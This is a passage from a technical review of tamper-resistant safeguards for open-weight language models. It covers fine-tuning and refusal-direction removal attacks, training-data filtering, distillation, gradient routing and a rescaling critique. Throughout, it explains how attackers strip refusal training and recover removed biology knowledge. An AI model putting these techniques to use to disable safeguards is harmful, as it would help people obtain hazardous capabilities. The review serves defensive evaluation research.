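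Hossain and colleagues therefore also tuned the settings of Booster and one version of TAR against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning helped against this attack, and Booster on Qwen3-8B reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence, tuned or untuned. A developer who tested the tuned Booster only against the weak attack could reasonably have concluded that it worked.

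The two larger models were no harder to attack. In shorter searches with LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

However, TamperBench measures refusal rather than the removal of knowledge. Hossain and colleagues say that their toolkit could also evaluate models that lack the knowledge in the first place, but they did not focus on these. A score of 0.74 shows that someone has made a model comply with harmful requests in a specific and convincing way, but not that the model could regain facts that unlearning had actually removed.

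### Removing the refusal direction

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist an attacker who trains the model, but direction removal requires no training. Kuo and colleagues tested it on both defences, using the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests as the direction to remove. They also tried forcing the reply to begin with a compliant phrase. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a public set of harmful requests.

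| Defence | No attack | Forced opening | Direction removal | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM appeared safer than the ordinary model, but removing a direction from its weights made it nearly as harmful. Its opposing gradients don't stop an attacker who doesn't follow a gradient. TAR held up much better, but its model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the original.

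To get these success rates, Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model, one for every combination of layer and editing strength, and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful reply. An attacker can do this too, but this way of counting makes the 26% success rate for TAR hard to interpret. If the automatic judge wrongly labelled 0.3% of safe replies as harmful, and these errors were independent, 96 attempts would produce a false success on about 25% of requests. Errors on the same request are probably related, which would lower that figure. Sampling 96 replies from the unedited TAR model and counting successes in the same way would be a good control.

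Kuo and colleagues also report success rates for an attacker who picks one edit in advance, using a separate set of requests. The rate was 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR, barely above the rate with no attack. So most of the result for TAR depends on the large search, but the result for SEAM doesn't.

The evidence on TAR is inconsistent in other ways too. For this model, the main table and the attack-budget tables agree on BeaverTails but differ on AdvBench and HarmBench, two other sets of requests. The main table lists success rates of 62% and 33% for direction removal on TAR, while the attack-budget tables list 68% and 77% for what should be the same search. For the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, even the BeaverTails figure differs, at 16% in one table and 10% in another. In a separate comparison with a different judge, direction removal succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails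 requests against TAR. On Gemma-3-1B, a much smaller model, it reached 76%. TAR probably resists direction removal better than SEAM, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

That separate comparison also tested fine-tuning, the attack these defences are meant to resist. Fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of requests against the ordinary model, 73.4% against SEAM and 50.4% against TAR.

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds direction removal to the simulated attacks. Every few steps, the developer finds the layer at which removing the direction does most to make harmful replies likely. Write $\tilde\theta$ for the weights after that edit. The developer then minimises

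$$-\log \ell_h(\tilde\theta) + 2\,\ell_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)$$

The first term makes the edited model worse at producing harmful replies, and the second keeps the unedited model refusing. To save computation, the method treats the gradient at $\tilde\theta$ as though it applied to $\theta$, much as TAR does with its simulated fine-tuning.

Kuo and colleagues report a 10 to 20% reduction in attack success, though individual results vary around that range. On Gemma-3-1B, ART cut the success of direction removal from 80% to 64% for SEAM, from 76% to 55% for TAR, and from 93% to 49% for the model with neither. It also made that last model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

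On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, but adding it to TAR lowered the share of requests on which fine-tuning succeeded from 50.4% to 43.0%, and the share for direction removal from 83% to 67%. ART trains against edits to one layer at a time, and the tests used the same kind of edit. An attacker who knew about ART could remove directions at several layers at once, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU.

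*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same general criticism of tamper-resistance research. It argues that tests covering only harmful fine-tuning are incomplete, because people who run a model on their own hardware can manipulate its prompts or internal activations much more easily than they can retrain it.

### What a test should report

A defender who wants to say how much a safeguard is worth needs an estimate of what it costs to break. In the notation used above, this is

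$$C(\theta) = \min_{a}\ \{\text{cost}(a) : H(a(\theta)) \ge h,\ U(a(\theta)) \ge u\}$$

where $h$ is the level of harm that counts as a failure. Every successful attack gives an upper limit on $C$, because someone may later find a cheaper one. Failed attacks give no lower limit, however many there are. The test therefore has to include several types of attack, at least fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data, direction removal and an attack on the inputs. Casper and colleagues list others that researchers have not yet studied adversarially against tamper-resistant training, including pruning, quantisation and merging a model with another one.

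Testers also need to use sufficiently strong attacks, tune each one's settings to the defence it faces, and run it with several random seeds. The experiment with Booster showed that a very good result against a weak attack can mean almost nothing, even if the tester has tuned that attack.

Testers should then plot harmfulness and ability against the compute used in the attack, alongside the same curves for an undefended model under the same attack. A single result at a fixed number of steps can't show whether the safeguard was close to failing, or whether the attack had already destroyed the model's abilities. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from Carlini and colleagues' 2019 work on attacking machine-learning models in general. The tester doubles the length of the attack and sees whether it does better. Carlini and colleagues saw few realistic situations in which an attacker can run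 100 iterations but not 1,000.

Papers usually take too little care over the unit they use to measure an attacker's effort. Hossain and colleagues, for example, cite the comparison by Casper and colleagues with both sides in steps, but the published version counts the developers' claims in examples. Counting only the steps in the best run also understates the effort, because an attacker who needs 40 trials to find good settings has to run all 40. However, the attacker only has to do this search once, and can then share the settings or the finished model.

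A test of unlearning needs to measure the model's knowledge as well as its harmful replies, and ideally compare it with a model that never learned the material. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether the model has relearned biology or has only stopped refusing to discuss it.

A developer can also make a narrower claim and test it properly. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can judge from such a rating what the safe is good for, even though it doesn't guarantee that nobody will ever open it. A developer might similarly claim that no attack from a published list restores more than a stated amount of accuracy using less than a stated amount of computing.

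Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

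## Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

Most of the defences described so far start from a model that has already learned the unwanted material, and try to make that material hard to recover. A developer who controls a model's original training can instead leave the material out, or confine it to a part of the model that they later delete. Someone who starts from a finished model can try to copy only its wanted behaviour into fresh weights. If any of these methods works, the attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the model the missing facts.

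### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from English web pages. The final stage, which developers call annealing, used 50 billion tokens from a mixture richer in scientific papers and worked instructions.

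Their filter has two stages:

1. A large language model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and picked out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After a second check, this produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flags documents that contain at least two of them and keeps the rest without further review.
2. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads each flagged document and estimates how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold.

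The "strong" filter skips the second stage and removes every document the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main training data (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% in the annealing data. The "weak" filter treats the main data the same way but uses both stages on the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

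Using the blocklist alone removes a lot of harmless text. On a test set, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share is probably much lower on the open web, where relevant documents are rarer.

Running both filtering stages on all the data would add only 0.83% to the computation for training one model. But a developer who has already finished a model would have to train it again, which in this case took 128 GPUs about five days.

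### What a model without the knowledge scores

O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three large language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. To measure knowledge better, the researchers made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other shows the model only the question and checks which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability, adjusting for length.

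| Training data | Full WMDP-Bio | Without the 405 questions | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the full benchmark they still scored around 40%.

That 40% affects how to interpret the unlearning results in earlier sections. Most of the unlearned models scored between 24% and 32% on WMDP-Bio, and researchers treated 25% as the target. But a model that had never learned the material would probably score well above 25%, because it could still use the shortcuts. A score near 25% therefore suggests that unlearning interfered with how the model answers the questions, beyond any knowledge it removed. The comparison is rough, since the base models differ and filtering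 may have left some knowledge behind. The shortcuts also don't account for the main relearning results. Ten general biology texts raised Łucki and colleagues' RMU model to 61.6%, higher than any of the three large models scored from the options alone.

The filtered models could also have scored low because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the test without shortcut questions, so the gap between them remained.

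### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

To attack the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology forget set, which contains 24,453 papers. They trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA.

They report that the filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times the fine-tuning withstood by their comparison models, which used circuit breaking with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

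The most effective attack used optimised changes to the activations, which raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions surprisingly far. It failed when the options were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made this attack less effective.

Each full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". They expect the greater obstacle to be suitable training data, which may cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help to assemble. They couldn't test this in their experiment, because the attackers already had a curated set of papers on exactly the right subject.

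The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers trained them only until they passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and did not teach them to hold conversations. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data, or learn it from fewer examples.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 studies in which filtering toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to attack with prompts after safety training. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas a model doesn't need such precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. This hypothesis would explain why results on biology don't carry over to toxicity.

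They also tried to teach the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors, then mixed the result into the annealing data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology instead of lowering them, perhaps because even false text about the subject helped the models spot plausible answers.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology forget set and had a language model write a question about each, designed to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from. But no defence they tested, including filtering combined with circuit breaking,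 withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing for looking up a single fact, but weaker if the model is needed to combine and explain many documents that the attacker doesn't understand.

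The provider of a closed model could make use of the weakness by keeping sensitive papers in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for approved users.

### Copying behaviour into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. For each position in a text, the developer compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next word $w$, and adjusts the student to reduce

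$$\sum_w p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{p_{\text{student}}(w)}$$

The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. It depends only on the student's outputs, so it does not directly constrain what the weights contain.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model, the teacher, on the English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the teacher on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up with outputs almost identical to the teacher's.

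When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the other two. The student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. The formerly bilingual student had therefore kept some of its Korean, even though its outputs matched those of an ideal model. A developer who judged unlearning only by comparing outputs with a retrained model's would have accepted both students.

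A real developer doesn't have an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead. They tried unlearning with gradient difference, RMU, and a method that makes the model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible, then distilled each unlearned model into a student that started from random weights. The students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher still had Korean somewhere in its weights but no longer showed it in its outputs, so the student had little chance to learn it.

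How much protection distillation gives depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In one experiment, the teacher was meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The uncertainty method produced a teacher with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher scored 6.8% and 62%, and distilling from it gave less protection.

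Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues therefore also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that draws noise of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. A larger $\alpha$ makes the student more resistant to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% of the computation, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

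UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, and attacked the model in seven ways. UNDO consistently slowed relearning on WMDP, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. The researchers attribute this to insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model.

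That experiment used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. Anyone could reverse this by multiplying the weights by 4/3, so the damage alone removes no information, and any real removal must happen during the repair. The repair used so little text that some of the knowledge may well have survived.

Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it adds little to their costs.

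### Confining a topic to removable parameters

If a filter misses some unwanted documents, the model learns from them as it would from any others. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that can tolerate missed documents. The developer reserves part of the model for the unwanted topic. When the model trains on text labelled with that topic, the method blocks gradients so that mostly the reserved part learns from it. The developer deletes that part after training.

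Cloud and colleagues argue that the method works on unlabelled text because of an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned useful features for a topic, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that topic. Its predictions on that text are then already fairly good, so the rest of the model has less error to learn from.

In one experiment, they trained a model so that whenever the next word was "California", the training signal passed through only one chosen number in its activations. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not labelled those words.

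They then tested removal on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to make it forget stories about trees and forests. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them had labels, filtering was the most robust method. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

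Their largest test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved part raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first it damaged general performance too. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text and then fine-tuned it on two virology papers. After that, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was therefore selective, but fine-tuning on two papers is a very weak attack.

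Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version, selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parts of the model in use | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as safe | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

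Training on safe text with the removable part switched off prepares the model to work without that part. The new method also blocks the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked those of the activations. Blocking activation gradients interferes with learning elsewhere in the network and still lets some of the unwanted text change weights outside the removable part.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The removable part of each layer was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. They compared this method with filtering the training data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model's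 prediction error on biology down to that of a model trained on all the articles.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

All three methods that act during training lasted about seven times as long as RMU. Selective gradient masking did as well as the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Its small lead over the weak filter may not mean much, because the masked model was also slightly worse at general text. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

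The method needs 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, but one training run gives the developer two models. One is for trusted users and has the sensitive knowledge, and the other is for everyone else and lacks it.

To measure how well the method handles missed documents, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish text as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which is equivalent to less than 1% of the missed text leaking into the rest of the model. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters. None of the models was capable enough to be tested on WMDP, so they could only measure prediction error.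 They also expect models trained this way to use dangerous text in a prompt just as filtered models do.

A document can also contain a few unwanted passages among many useful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. It reports that this balances removing unwanted abilities and keeping others better than document filtering does, with larger benefits in larger models. It also reports that the result resists adversarial fine-tuning and that the method tolerates imperfect labels. But the classifier looks for tokens related to a subject, which is broader than the ability a developer wants to prevent, and the paper recommends using other safeguards as well.

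### Identical outputs, different learning speeds

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the conclusion that filtering makes a model resistant to fine-tuning. Several of them had worked on spectral deformation, and their argument relies on the same kind of rescaling, which changes how fast a model learns but not what it outputs.

Their main example uses attention, the part of a language model that decides which earlier words matter for the current one. For each token, an attention head computes a query vector $\mathbf{q}$ and a key vector $\mathbf{k}$, and uses the dot products between queries and keys to decide how much each token draws on the others. Multiplying all the queries by a number $\alpha$ and dividing all the keys by it changes nothing, because

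$$(\alpha\,\mathbf{q})\cdot\Big(\frac{\mathbf{k}}{\alpha}\Big) = \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}$$

The rescaled model gives the same output for every input, but it learns differently. If $\alpha$ is 10, the query weights are ten times larger, so changing one of them by a fixed amount has a tenth of the effect, and its gradient is a tenth as large. Each step of plain gradient descent is therefore a tenth as long and has a hundredth of the effect. Compared with the original model, the queries learn 100 times more slowly and the keys 100 times faster.

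Rosati and colleagues applied this to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and tested it on the other 100. The table shows averages over three runs and the median number of updates needed to reach 60% on the training questions.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% |
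|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the model's weights were scaled.

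That goes further than the experiment supports. O'Brien and colleagues claimed resistance to 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers, and three runs of 293 updates on test questions don't test that claim. The unfiltered model still scores higher on the held-out questions, at 60.0% to 54.0%. With only 100 questions, the sampling error is about five points, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

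Another problem is that Rosati and colleagues used the full benchmark, including the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had removed because models could answer them from the options alone. A model trained on more than a thousand questions from this benchmark could easily learn such shortcuts. One of the three large models scored 54.7% without seeing the questions, so the rescaled filtered model's 54.0% could reflect shortcuts as much as new knowledge of biology. Repeating the experiment with the options hidden would help separate the two.

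The result for the slowed unfiltered model is also hard to interpret. The model scored 42.7% on the held-out questions after the attack, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured 52.8% on the whole benchmark before any attack, so the fine-tuning may have damaged what the model already knew. If so, the low score doesn't show the slow recovery that a defender wants.

The comparison also didn't treat the two models equally. Rosati and colleagues argue that a fair test should use the scaling that is fastest for the attacker, but they compared a rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered one at its original scale. The unfiltered model might also have learned faster with a better scaling. They used one learning rate throughout, and tuning it separately for each model might have had an effect similar to rescaling. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients.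 With Adam, a rescaling by 10 should change the learning speeds by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

### What missing information can guarantee

The mathematical part of the challenge is stronger because it needs only a counterexample. Rosati and colleagues ask whether knowing how much information a model contains can alone guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps.

Take a model with a single weight $\theta$, which starts at zero. It trains on eleven examples, one step each. Ten are safe and have the label 0. The eleventh is harmful, and its label $Y$ is either +1 or −1. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way towards the current label. If the harmful example comes last, $\theta$ ends at $0.1\,Y$. If it comes first, the ten safe updates shrink its effect to

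$$0.1 \times 0.9^{10}\,Y \approx 0.035\,Y$$

In both cases the sign of $\theta$ gives away the harmful label, so the weight holds exactly the same information about it.

The attacker now fine-tunes on the harmful example, also with a step size of 0.1, until the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - Y)^2$ is no more than 0.1. The loss starts at 0.405 if the harmful example came last and at about 0.466 if it came first, and each update multiplies it by 0.81. After seven updates the losses are about 0.093 and 0.107, so the attacker needs seven updates in the first case and eight in the second. A weight that had never seen the harmful example would start with a loss of 0.5 and also need eight, so an attacker or an evaluator can't tell from the number of updates whether the information was there.

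The difference is small, but Rosati and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 160-million-parameter language model. The model generally relearned a target task faster when training on that task came later in a long sequence of other text.

A second example shows that a model whose output carries no information about the answer can still learn the task almost at once. Suppose the input $x$ is either +1 or −1, the right answer is always $x$, and the model predicts $ax$ with $a = 0$. Its output is then always zero. One gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, which makes every prediction correct. The model learns this fast because its input already contains everything the task needs. A filtered language model may be in a similar position if it has already learned from the permitted biology most of what it needs to understand the forbidden part.

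These examples also make relearning speed a less reliable sign of hidden knowledge. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to recognise two categories of news and then made it unlearn them. The unlearned model took about 252 updates to relearn the categories, while the same pretrained model without that training learned them in only 75. The two weren't well matched, because the second model was much worse at recognising other categories. In one run, rescaling the unlearned model reduced its relearning time from 280 updates to 25.

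Removing information can still be useful. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning can both slow an attack in practice, and that their results don't affect information-based guarantees for a model nobody retrains. If the weights contain nothing about a fact, and the fact doesn't follow from anything else the model knows, then deleting a direction, pruning or rounding can't bring it back. The attacker has to supply it, either as training text or in the prompt. To guarantee that the training will also be slow, a developer would have to limit how much progress any allowed attack can make at every step, whatever scaling, optimiser and learning rate the attacker chooses.
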